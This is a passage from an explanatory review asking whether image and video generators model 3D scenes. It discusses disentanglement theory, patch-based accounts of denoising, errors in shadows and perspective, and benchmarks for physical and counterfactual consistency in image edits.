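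*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes the procedure in three stages. The edit happens in the early steps, ordinary denoising follows, and the last steps add a little fresh noise, which Kwon and colleagues introduced to improve quality.

According to Kwon and colleagues, the same shift has a similar effect on different pictures, larger shifts have proportionally larger effects, and shifts remain consistent across denoising steps. Separate factors should behave this way. However, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) found directions that apply only to individual samples, though they overlap considerably. Averaging them gives a general direction, but it sometimes makes changes that aren't natural for a given picture. *SCALEX* (2025) reports that ordinary h-space activations are noisy and depend heavily on the denoising step.

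Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate attributes. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained one on h-space and then used CLIP to find which features moved pictures towards a written description of each attribute. They measured precision as a ratio:

precision = average change in the intended attribute ÷ average change in the other attributes

| Edit | Kwon and colleagues' method | He and colleagues' method |
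|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.06 |

The edit for a big nose had a ratio of about 1, so it changed the average unrelated attribute about as much as the nose. The scores vary a lot between pictures (for smiling, the newer method's standard deviation is 2.3), and the ratio counts legitimate consequences of an edit as side effects. Still, a model with fully separate factors should do much better.

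Both groups worked with U-Nets trained on narrow collections such as faces, churches or animals, while *SCALEX* applies h-space to a model that follows text prompts. Diffusion transformers lack the U-Net bottleneck that h-space is taken from, so the method doesn't carry over directly to most newer text-to-image generators. Xu and colleagues found that single features in transformers can control colour and material, but editing those features also changed other parts of the picture to varying degrees.

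In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) edited the encoded prompts given to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image transformer, rather than the generator's activations. They gave each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten numbers and trained a small network to rebuild encoded prompts from these blocks. When they replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond, the hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though other parts of the image sometimes changed too. This shows that hair colour is easy to separate in the encoded prompt, but it gives little evidence about whether the generator separates the causes of the picture once it has the prompt.

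### Why pictures alone cannot settle the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that there is no general way to learn disentangled factors from pictures alone. If two or more independent factors produce the pictures, infinitely many other sets of factors fit the same pictures. Each of these sets has exactly the same probability distribution as the original factors, but every factor in it depends on every original one.

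The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two factors. Let z1 be the car's distance and z2 the height of the sun, both measured from their averages and drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

u = (z1 + z2)/√2

v = (z1 − z2)/√2

This rotates the pair by 45 degrees. The bell curve in two dimensions is perfectly round, so u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. If R(z1, z2) is the renderer that draws the street, there is a second renderer

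R′(u, v) = R((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2)

which produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. But an increase of 1 in u raises both z1 and z2 by 0.71, so the car moves away and the sun rises together. A learning method that sees only pictures receives identical data in both cases and must give the same answer, which therefore has to be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors. The argument also works for independent factors with other distributions, because one can stretch each of them into a bell curve, rotate them and stretch them back.

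*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help. But it adds that the theorem does not account for any special structure in the real world, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors.

Locatello and colleagues also got discouraging results when they trained more than 12,000 small models on seven simple datasets, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's constraint raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

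The theorem applies less directly to text-to-image models, because captions are a form of label. "Red car" and "blue car" separate colour from shape, and "at sunset" partly describes the light. Captions rarely give a car's distance or the exact direction of the sun, so they help least with the factors that matter most for a model of the scene.

### How a preference for simplicity could help

The second renderer, R′, produces the same pictures as R, but its definition contains R plus a rotation. If training favours simple solutions, it might favour R. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. The paper treats each latent variable as either +1 or −1, since computers store everything as bits. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of them. The paper measures a function's complexity by its degree, which is the number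 of variables in the longest product.

Suppose z1 records whether it is night and z2 records whether the car is red, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. A network could store z1 and z2, or it could store z1 and the product z1·z2, which records whether the two answers match. Both pairs contain the same information. Reporting whether the car is red has degree 1 with the first pair but degree 2 with the second, because the network has to multiply its two stored variables. The second pair is better for reporting whether the answers match. If training includes more tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables, z1 and z2, the first pair gives a lower total degree across tasks.

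Zhang and colleagues show that, for any single task, a direct solution is at least as simple as one that first recovers the latent variables. Sharing those variables across many tasks is simpler overall when it reduces the total degree by more than d², where d is the number of latent variables. With ten variables and a reduction of 2 per task, this requires more than 50 tasks. Their main theorem is that, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers every true variable, except that their order and signs may differ.

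The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The picture has to determine the latent variables completely, every combination of their values has to occur, and training has to find the solution with the lowest total degree. Tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables have to be more likely, and there has to be at least a small chance of a task whose answer is one of the variables. The network's architecture also has to suit this measure of simplicity. A photograph in which a car hides part of a shop window breaks the first assumption, because several scenes could have produced the same picture. Some combinations of values are also so rare that a training set may not contain them.

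It is also unclear whether denoising counts as many tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider reconstructing an input a poor task for learning latent variables, because a network can just copy the input, and they expect filling in masked parts of an image to work better. Removing light noise is close to copying, but removing heavy noise is more like filling in missing parts, so a diffusion model may get some of the benefit. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for separate factors in image generators, but not to assume they exist.

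### Factors of the scene or habits of photographers

A direction that corresponds to a cause in the scene should behave differently from one that reflects attributes that occur together in training photographs. One possible check is whether two edits commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Edits along fixed directions in a GAN's code pass this test even if the directions are badly entangled, because adding glasses and then age gives the same sum as adding age and then glasses. The test becomes informative if researchers find the direction again after each edit, as they might with directions that apply only to individual samples, and then compare the pictures from the two orders.

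A more useful test of fixed directions is whether an edit has the same effect after another edit. Härkönen and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. Their edit for wrinkles aged adult faces but had almost no effect on children, and edits for makeup had little or no effect on male faces. Their edits for "masculine" and "adult" worked in every combination except a masculine child. Children with wrinkles are very rare, so it makes sense for a generator not to produce them by default. But a man can easily wear lipstick, and a network with a separate factor for lipstick should be able to generate an image of a man wearing it.

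The same study found directions that changed several things together with no causal link between them in the scene. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while family cars tended to appear in woods or on city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the backgrounds in car advertising. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. These directions are better described as types of photograph than as factors of the scene.

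Tests across a wide range of values give mixed results. Shen and colleagues could turn a face smoothly from side to side, even though they had found the direction using only the categories "left" and "right". The GAN could also produce profile views that were scarce in its training data. Both results fit a real factor for pose. Other edits, such as gender, worked near the boundary but turned the face into a different person when they went too far. Ordinary codes almost never lie more than 5 units from a boundary, so failures beyond that point may only show what happens to abnormal inputs. But He and colleagues found that even moderately strengthening Kwon and colleagues' smile edit also changed identity, hairstyle and gender. They suggest that the direction mixes several attributes, some too weak to notice in small edits.

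The best test would change the correlations between factors while keeping the factors the same. Researchers could render two sets of street scenes, one in which sports cars usually appear on open roads and one in which they are equally common everywhere, and train the same generator on each. If the generator learns separate factors, making a car sportier should leave the road unchanged in both cases. The nearest existing comparison is between the two GANs that Shen and colleagues studied. Smiling and gender are correlated in one training set but not in the other, which may lead to different representations. But the two GANs also have different designs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training photographs.

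### A partial pass

Image generators easily meet the compression part of this criterion but only partly meet the separation part. The best evidence of separation is for pose, viewpoint and zoom in GANs, where a few directions control these factors across many pictures and random directions do not. StyleGAN's separate maps for surface colour and shading are also consistent with separation. Attributes such as age, glasses and type of car are less cleanly separated, and some of the side effects of changing them clearly come from how photographers tend to take pictures.

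Conclusions about text-to-image diffusion models must be more tentative, because most of the measurements concern faces in narrower models and few concern physical factors such as the direction of the light. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't rule out separate factors in these models, since captions and a preference for simple solutions could both help the models learn them. So far, experiments have found a compressed mixture of scene factors and common combinations, more organised than a stock of patches but much less organised than a graphics engine's scene file.

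## Does modelling photographs well require modelling a 3D world?

Strictly speaking, no. A generator could match the statistics of photographs exactly without representing any scene, although such a generator would probably not fit into a network of realistic size. The question matters because a popular argument tries to infer scene structure from the quality of the pictures alone, without looking at activations:

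1. Photographs are projections of three-dimensional scenes.
2. The cheapest accurate account of which photographs occur, and how often, represents those scenes.
3. Training finds cheap accounts.
4. A generator that models photographs well therefore represents scenes.

Each premise contains some truth, but none is strong enough to carry the conclusion without further evidence.

### What a perfect denoiser would compute

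Let s be a scene, including the lights and the position of the camera, and let x be a photograph. The probability of x is

p(x) = ∫ p(x | s) p(s) ds

Here p(s) is how often people photograph the scene s, and p(x | s) is the probability that the camera then records x. The integral sums over all the scenes that could have produced the photograph.

During training, the network receives the noisy mixture z = t·x + (1 − t)·n. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, explain that the lowest possible error comes from the posterior mean. This is the average of all the clean images that could be behind the noise, weighted by how probable each one is. If the camera adds no randomness of its own, each scene produces exactly one picture, R(s), and the ideal denoiser is

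D(z) = ∫ R(s) p(s | z) ds

where the weight p(s | z) is proportional to

p(s) · exp(−|z − t·R(s)|² / (2(1 − t)²))

A scene therefore has a large weight if people often photograph it and its picture, multiplied by t, is close to the noisy array. The network has to predict the direction v = (D(z) − z)/(1 − t), where D(z) is the weighted average of the pictures.

Suppose only two equally common scenes are possible. One has a dark car at a certain spot (value 0), and the other has a pale wall there (value 1). At t = 0.5, the noisy value at that spot is 0.4. The exponential is 0.73 for the car and 0.98 for the wall, so the probability of the wall is 0.98/(0.73 + 0.98) = 0.57. The ideal prediction is 0.57·1 + 0.43·0 = 0.57, a grey that is in neither scene.

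The formula for D(z) seems to require a denoiser to consider scenes. But many scenes produce the same picture, and their weights can be added up before taking the average:

D(z) = ∫ x p(x | z) dx

The scenes no longer appear, and the result is the same for every z. Similarly, (a + b)² and a² + 2ab + b² are the same function. With a = 3 and b = 4, both give 49, but only the first calculation produces 7 along the way. Even a network that matched D(z) perfectly could therefore compute it with or without a description of the scene. The best reason to expect such a description is that a network has no room to store every picture separately, as the comparison of description lengths showed.

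### One photograph fits many scenes

A photograph is a projection of a 3D scene, and different scenes can produce the same photograph. For example, a photograph of a perfect scale model of a street can look identical to one of the real street if the camera's distance is scaled by the same factor.

The bas-relief ambiguity is less obvious. It applies to matte surfaces when the light and the camera are both far away. Let b be an arrow that points straight out of the surface at some point, with a length equal to the share of light the surface reflects there. Let L be an arrow towards the light, with a length equal to the light's strength. The brightness of a lit point is

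b1·L1 + b2·L2 + b3·L3

where the third direction points to the camera. Now flatten the surface to a fraction λ of its depth, as a sculptor does when carving a relief, then repaint it and move the light so that

b becomes (b1, b2, b3/λ)

L becomes (L1, L2, λ·L3)

The λ cancels, so the brightness doesn't change. For example, b = (0.3, 0, 0.4) and L = (1, 0, 1) give a brightness of 0.7. At half the depth, b = (0.3, 0, 0.8) and L = (1, 0, 0.5) also give 0.7, provided the paint at this point reflects 85% of the light instead of 50%. The full ambiguity also allows the surface to be tilted, so it can change which of two points is nearer.

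Photographs alone therefore can't determine whether a scene contains deep objects with plain paint or shallow ones with elaborate paint. This ambiguity is similar to the one in the theorem about disentangled factors, but here a preference for simplicity helps identify the true scene. In the flattened world, every car would be squashed towards whichever camera was photographing it, so the same model of car would need a different shape and paint for each photograph. An account in which cars keep one shape is shorter. Simplicity doesn't help with overall size, because a world twice as large is just as simple. So there is good reason to expect a generator to represent relative depth, but not distances in metres.

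Even a generator that represents depth may not represent a 3D world. A depth map from the camera's position, with a colour for each point, contains everything visible in the picture, but not the back of a car or the room behind a closed door. Other photographs show the backs of similar cars, but a network could learn front and rear views as separate patterns without combining them into one solid shape. That would fit Ding's finding that viewpoint probes failed on realistic objects in two diffusion transformers. The surfaces facing the camera don't always determine the picture, because a mirror can show the back of a car and something outside the picture can cast a shadow into it. But such cases usually affect only a small part of the image.

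### How little a wrong shadow costs

The training objective penalises errors in proportion to their area and the square of their magnitude, and most lighting errors are small in both. In a noisy picture where a car's shadow is hidden but the bright side of a lamp post is still visible, a network that infers the sun's direction from the lamp post can put the shadow on the correct side of the car. If the network has learned only that cars have shadows, it should predict a shadow half as dark on each side.

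Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the shadow covers 2% of the picture, and it darkens the asphalt by 0.3. The hedging network is wrong by 0.15 over 4% of the picture, so its extra squared error is

0.04 · 0.15² = 0.0009

An error of 0.03 in every pixel would cost the same. That is about 4 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. If the hidden detail is a reflection covering 0.2% of the picture, with the same error of 0.15, the cost is 0.000045. This equals an error of less than one brightness level everywhere. (Most generators measure the error on the latent image rather than on pixels, so the real figures differ.)

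Flow matching also gives such errors little weight when modelling the sun would be most useful. Since v = (x − z)/(1 − t), the squared error in the predicted clean image is multiplied by 1/(1 − t)². At t = 0.2, when noise still hides the shadow, this factor is about 1.6. At t = 0.9, it is 100, but by then the shadow is visible and the network can keep it in place without modelling the sun at all. Developers can change the balance by training more often at some noise levels than at others.

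A large network trained for long enough may learn to avoid even a small penalty. But judging by these numbers, a generator should learn the rough layout of a street, which affects most of the picture, well before it learns to make every reflection match the objects around it. It could stop improving somewhere between the two and still produce very good pictures.

### Local patches as an alternative

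The claim that training finds a simple account has a further problem. The ideal denoiser for a finite training set outputs a weighted average of the photographs in that set. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes how a program that follows this denoiser exactly ends up copying a training photograph. As the array gets closer to one photograph, that photograph receives more weight and pulls the array more strongly towards itself. Perfect success at the training task would thus produce something like the imagined archive, and a generator can make new pictures only because it falls short of this.

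Kamb and Ganguli propose that small convolutional networks are limited in two ways. Their output at each pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood, and they apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best possible denoiser under these restrictions compares each neighbourhood with all the patches in the training photographs, then moves the central pixel towards the central pixels of the patches that match best. Different parts of the picture can follow different photographs, which produces a mosaic. With one all-black and one all-white training picture and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, this procedure can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, constrained only by the requirement that each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood.

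This theory has no trained weights, but Kamb and Ganguli fitted its one setting, the neighbourhood size at each noise level, to the networks. The neighbourhood shrinks during denoising to less than about 5 pixels. At that size, each side of a garment is generated without information from the other, and both the theory and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli used it and a trained network to generate pictures from the same noise, then compared the results. They measured the match with r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the theory predicts, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. For networks with only convolutional layers, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. For a U-Net with self-attention, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, a collection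 of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. In many of those cases, the network seemed to form a coherent object out of the theory's mosaic.

Niedoba and colleagues put several patch theories through a similar test against a diffusion network, and also compared that network with a second one. The table shows r² for pictures made from the same noise:

| Prediction from | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
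|---|---|---|---|
| A second neural network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Ideal denoiser for the training set | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Best earlier patch theory | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Improved patch theory | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The Wiener filter is a classical method that predicts each clean pixel as a weighted sum of noisy ones, using only the correlations between pixels. It does about as well as the patch theories without looking up any patches. An r² of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a network works by combining patches. Much of the score probably comes from broad areas of colour and brightness, which almost any reasonable method gets right. Niedoba and colleagues report that the patch theories' pictures lack global coherence, which a scene model would be expected to provide.

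All these pictures are 64 pixels wide or smaller, and most have a single subject. None shows a street with several objects at different depths, and none has a text prompt.

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional layers, shows local patterns similar to those in convolutional generators. They concluded that the patterns come from correlations between pixels in the training pictures. Newer generators mostly lack convolutional layers too, but a transformer trained on the same pictures should still learn to rely heavily on nearby pixels.

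*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) tested this by hiding most of a noisy picture from a trained diffusion transformer, revealing a few patches at a time, and measuring how well it restored one target patch. The error fell quickly as the first patches appeared, showing that much of the denoising was local. Noisier pictures required a wider context. At low noise, patches chosen by the attention layers for each picture worked better than any fixed choice, but at high noise the nearest patches worked about as well or better.

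The patch theories in Niedoba and colleagues' comparison use the same neighbourhood for every picture, so they miss part of what transformers do. This doesn't show that the attention layers are following the scene, because they could be selecting patches with a similar texture. The advantage of attention also appeared late in denoising, which counts slightly against a scene account because Stable Diffusion settles its layout early. However, early patches are so noisy that the attention layers may have been unable to select the relevant ones.

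Small convolutional generators work surprisingly like the imagined program that stitches patches together. The patch theories are untested on text-to-image models, and would have to explain why changing the internal values that a depth probe reads rearranges a whole picture in Stable Diffusion. A mixture seems most likely, with local rules for texture and some representation of the scene for layout.

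### LeCun's objection to generating pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks systems need world models but shouldn't learn them by predicting pixels. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes LeCun, then at Meta, calling pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" for training a world model for recognition or planning. He argues that a language model can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to each symbol in a finite list, but there is no such list of possible next frames in a video. Those frames could differ in the position of every leaf, and most of those differences don't matter for deciding what to do.

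LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, also learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, but it predicts an abstract description of the missing part instead of its pixels. For a tree in the wind, the description could record that there is a tree and leave out the leaves.

Diffusion avoids part of this problem because its denoising steps produce one sharp picture without listing all the possible ones. The objection about waste is harder to answer. The training objective does reward a network for getting the grain of the asphalt right, and the shadow calculation shows that it rewards the network very little for getting some facts about the scene right.

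The main reply is that generators turn out to be useful for vision. If generating pixels were hopeless as preparation for recognition, Stable Diffusion and Nano Banana Pro should not have produced such good depth maps after further training. There are still gaps. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025), the unmodified model did notably worse than specialist methods at removing reflections from photographs taken through glass. That task requires separating two scenes that overlap in one image. (The evaluation resized the model's outputs before scoring them, which may explain some of the gap.)

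These results count against the strong claim that pixel generation is doomed, at least for recognition. They don't show that it is efficient, and they provide little evidence about planning, which was a large part of LeCun's concern.

### Errors in perspective and shadows

If good generators had to model scenes accurately, their pictures should have correct perspective and shadows. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested this by training classifiers to tell generated pictures from photographs without showing them any pixels. Each classifier received one kind of geometric information:

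- the outlines of objects and their shadows
- the straight lines in the picture
- a perspective field, which estimates how each point in the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points (where parallel lines appear to meet)

The researchers used captioning models to describe real photographs of rooms and streets, then generated matching pictures from the captions. They also trained an ordinary classifier on pixels. The hardest tests contained only pictures that this classifier couldn't identify or got wrong, so telltale textures were unlikely to explain the results.

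The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. The geometric classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the classifier given only lines scored 0.82. For the generator Stable Diffusion XL, all three classifiers caught 54% of the indoor pictures in the difficult set, and all three missed only 2%.

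The classifiers were trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but they also identified pictures from others, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Adobe's Firefly. The exception was DeepFloyd, whose pictures they could identify only after training on its output.

A high AUC shows that the geometry in generated images differs from that in real photographs, but not necessarily that it is wrong. Many of the outdoor photographs came from a collection of driving scenes, and a generator that usually used a different camera height would be easy to spot even if its perspective were perfect. Sarkar and colleagues reduced this problem by also testing on recent photographs from social media and other websites. They also mapped which regions influenced the classifiers, and these often contained visible mistakes, such as two chairs in one room with shadows from different light sources. Some of the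 differences are clearly errors, but we can't work out how many from the AUC.

Sarkar and colleagues suggest that correct perspective and shadows require very precise coordination between distant parts of a picture. They suspect that the solution is a new kind of generator rather than more training data. Generators may also get shadows wrong because training penalizes these errors only slightly, in which case the solution would be a different training objective.

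These findings are consistent with Stable Diffusion's activations containing depth information, since a network can represent roughly where things are and still draw lines that miss the vanishing point by a few degrees. The findings also don't refute the argument that modelling photographs well requires a model of the scene. That argument applies only to generators that model photographs well, and by this measure the generators of 2023 didn't.

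Evidence about newer generators is patchier. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that text-to-image models still often fail to make parallel lines converge correctly, especially in pictures of buildings, but its named example is the older Stable Diffusion family. *PICABench* (2025) measures physical realism in edited pictures, a related but different task. Nano Banana Pro scored higher on realism than Nano Banana, and GPT-Image-1.5 scored higher than GPT-Image-1, but none of the four scored above 75 in any category. Neither paper repeats Sarkar and colleagues' tests on the leading generators of 2026. Those generators probably make fewer geometric errors, but it is unclear whether the three classifiers would still detect them.

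### Realism and physics in video

Video allows a more direct comparison between realism and physical accuracy, because researchers can film what actually happens next. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) built Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 physical scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles. A model receives either the first 3 seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, and has to generate the next 5 seconds. The score depends mainly on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment is.

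A version of Google's VideoPoet had the highest physics score of the eight models, 29.5. To measure realism, the researchers had the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out the generated video from a pair. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos by this measure, since Gemini identified them only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Videos from a version of Google's Lumiere were the easiest to detect, at 86.9%, but the model had the second-highest physics score, 23.0.

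Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight models. But with so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots and moving the camera, which are failures to follow instructions rather than errors in physics.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 35% of the test videos and movement unrelated to the experiment in 30%. Clearer prompts alone doubled the score of OpenAI's newer Sora 2, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Sora 2 had scored 42.8 with the original prompts in a single run in October 2025, so OpenAI's service seems to have changed since then. On the corrected benchmark, six newer models scored between 25 and 35. Rädsch and colleagues did not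 repeat the realism test, so it is unknown whether the more realistic of these models are also better at physics.

The reported record on the original benchmark is 62.6, from a method that guides a video generator with V-JEPA 2, the successor to LeCun's model. This gives LeCun's view some support, since a model that doesn't predict pixels apparently supplied something the generator lacked. But the generator still had to produce the video, so the result equally supports combining the two approaches.

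The individual failures are more convincing than the correlation. In one scenario, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. When Runway Gen 3 continues the video, a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Every frame looks like a good photograph, but the sequence is impossible. A generator of still pictures can fail in a similar way: each region looks right, but the shadows imply different positions for the sun. So before inferring a scene model from the quality of a generator's pictures, one has to check their perspective and shadows.

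## Do edits have the right consequences for the rest of the scene?

Edits often don't have the right consequences for the rest of the scene. An image editor asked to remove an object usually does so and fills the gap convincingly, but it may leave the object's shadow or reflection behind. On the main benchmark for such effects, the best editor passes about two thirds of the checks. Generators without special training on edits do worse, and may fill the gap with another object of the same kind.

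This matters for the fourth criterion, counterfactual consistency, which requires a change to affect everything that depends on it and nothing else.

### Three steps to a counterfactual picture

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this requirement exact using structural causal models. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes such a model as having background variables U, which depend on factors outside the model, and variables V, which the model computes. A function calculates each variable in V from its causes, and U has a probability distribution. For a photograph of a room, U could include the position of the window and the colour of the wall, while V could include the shadows and the picture itself.

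Suppose e is a photograph of a table with a lamp on it. Working out how the picture would have looked without the lamp takes three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Infer the background facts u from the photograph.
2. *Action.* Set the lamp to "absent" and leave every other function as it is.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute everything that depends on the lamp, using the same background facts.

Let R(lamp, u) be the picture that results from a choice about the lamp and the background facts u. The general formula in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) then becomes

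P(x) = ∫ 1[R(no lamp, u) = x] p(u | e) du

Here P(x) is the probability that x is the right picture, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A counterfactual edit draws the background facts from p(u | e), their probability given this particular photograph. If a user just prompts a generator for "a table without a lamp", the generator draws new background facts from p(u) instead. Suppose half of all such photographs are taken at night, but this one shows daylight in the window. The newly generated picture will be a night scene half the time, while the counterfactual picture never will. Both may look real. But if the background facts can change too, any difference between the original photograph and the new picture might come from showing a different room, so nobody can tell whether removing the lamp had the right effect.

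A photograph rarely determines everything about the background. If an edit removes a lamp, the wall behind it may or may not have a crack, so several pictures can be correct. A fair test can only require the newly visible wall to fit what the photograph shows.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures two consequences of the definition. An edit that changes nothing should return the original picture, and so should an edit followed by its reversal. These checks are useful, but an editor that ignored every request would pass both.

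### A lamp beside a mirror

Suppose the lamp is on, and shares the table with a mug. A mirror hangs beside it, and daylight comes through a window on the left. Light from separate sources adds up, so if we ignore light that bounces off the walls, the amounts at four places on the table might be:

| Place on the table | From the window | From the lamp | Total with the lamp | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
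| Open table | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Mug's shadow from the lamp | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Mug's shadow from the window | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lamp's shadow from the window | 0 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Turning off the lamp makes the mug's shadow from it disappear, because the table around the shadow darkens to match. The shadowed area itself gets the same light as before, so an editor that removed shadows by brightening dark patches would get this wrong. The mug's other shadow remains and gets darker, because the lamp no longer lights it.

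A correct edit therefore has to make these changes:

- The table and wall that the lamp was hiding become visible.
- The lamp's reflection disappears, and the mirror shows whatever the reflection was covering.
- The lamp's shadow from the window disappears.
- The table gets darker, the mug loses one shadow, and its other shadow deepens.

The mug itself, the mirror's frame, the camera's position and the daylight must not change.

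Output A might convincingly restore the patch of table where the lamp stood and leave every other pixel unchanged. Output B might show a realistic room without a lamp, but with the mug changed from white to blue and the daylight now coming from the right.

| Check | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp gone, gap plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection gone | No | Yes |
| Lamp's shadow gone | No | Yes |
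| Lamp's light gone | No | Yes |
| Mug unchanged | Yes | No |
| Daylight unchanged | Yes | No |
| Camera and mirror frame unchanged | Yes | Yes |

Output B passes five checks and Output A passes four, but B looks more like another plausible picture than the result of the edit. Output A keeps the right room but leaves it lit by a lamp that isn't there. Neither is counterfactually consistent. They fail in opposite ways, which the totals don't show, so a good benchmark should report the two kinds of failure separately.

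### Scores for physical consequences

*PICABench* does this for 900 edits of photographs and other images. Many of the requests resemble the lamp example. *From Statics to Dynamics* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, shows a request just to turn off the lamp in the room.

For each edit, people marked the regions where physical effects should be visible. GPT-5 then wrote four or five yes-or-no questions about those regions, which people checked. When an editor produces a picture, GPT-5 sees only the relevant region and answers the questions. An editor's accuracy is the percentage of answers that match the expected ones. The table shows the best and worst of the 13 editors, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and the open model DiMOO:

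| Dimension | Example of a correct effect | GPT-Image-1.5 | DiMOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light propagation | A shadow falls away from the light | 63% | 46% |
| Light-source effects | A new lamp lights what is near it | 73% | 29% |
| Reflection | A mirror shows the edited scene | 68% | 44% |
| Refraction | Glass bends the view behind it | 62% | 36% |
| Deformation | A rigid object keeps its shape | 66% | 39% |
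| Causality | An object falls when its support goes | 59% | 37% |
| Global state change | A new season alters the whole scene | 74% | 23% |
| Local state change | Only the heated part melts | 72% | 41% |
| Overall | | 67% | 36% |

Shadows have improved the least. From Google's Nano Banana to Nano Banana Pro, accuracy on light-source effects rose from 59% to 71%, but accuracy on light propagation stayed at about 60%. Between OpenAI's two models, the gains were 7 points on light sources and less than 2 on light propagation. Correct shadows are better evidence of a scene model than a room that looks lit, because a shadow's position depends on the direction of the light and the shape of the object, while a lit look depends partly on overall colour and brightness.

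The standard requests state only the edit. When the request also described the expected result, accuracy rose from 58% to 68% for Qwen-Image-Edit, from 49% to 63% for FLUX.1 Kontext, and from 45% to 66% for Bagel, another open model. These editors can evidently draw many effects that they leave out unless the request describes them, so part of the difficulty is working out what the effects should be. High scores for closed systems are therefore harder to interpret, since a language model may have added "and its reflection" to the request.

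*PICABench* separately measures how well editors preserve the area outside the edit, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical error of 10% of the full brightness range, and 40 decibels means 1%. Bagel preserved the most, at 28 decibels, but had one of the lower accuracies. GPT-Image-1 was much more accurate, at 61%, but preserved the least, at 15 decibels. These two editors roughly resemble outputs A and B. However, a correct edit can lower the preservation score, because turning off a lamp should darken parts of the room far from the lamp.

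Newer benchmarks suggest that exact preservation is still difficult. *PaintBench* (2026) uses program-generated scenes and compares each edit with the known correct image, pixel by pixel. The best of 11 models scored 17.1% out of a possible 100%. Striped backgrounds and many objects lowered scores. This standard is stricter than most users need, and a small misalignment could lower the score a lot, so the result doesn't mean that 83% of edits look wrong.

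*From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent editors on everyday requests, using a separate checklist for each one. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest in single-image editing, with 4.08 out of 5. Most of the items don't concern physics, so the result can't show how much GPT-Image-2 improved on its predecessor's 67%. The study does confirm that an edit can look good and still fail. One picture received full marks for visual quality and preservation even though the editor hadn't changed one of the objects it was asked to change.

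### Edits that break the laws of physics

*PhyEditBench* (Guo, He et al., 2026) contains 238 cases taken from real videos of events such as breaking, pouring and falling. Each case has a starting frame, two intermediate frames and a final frame. The editing model has to produce either the next state or the final one. GPT-4o compares the result with the real frames and scores it out of 10 on each of preservation, instruction following, physical plausibility and image quality.

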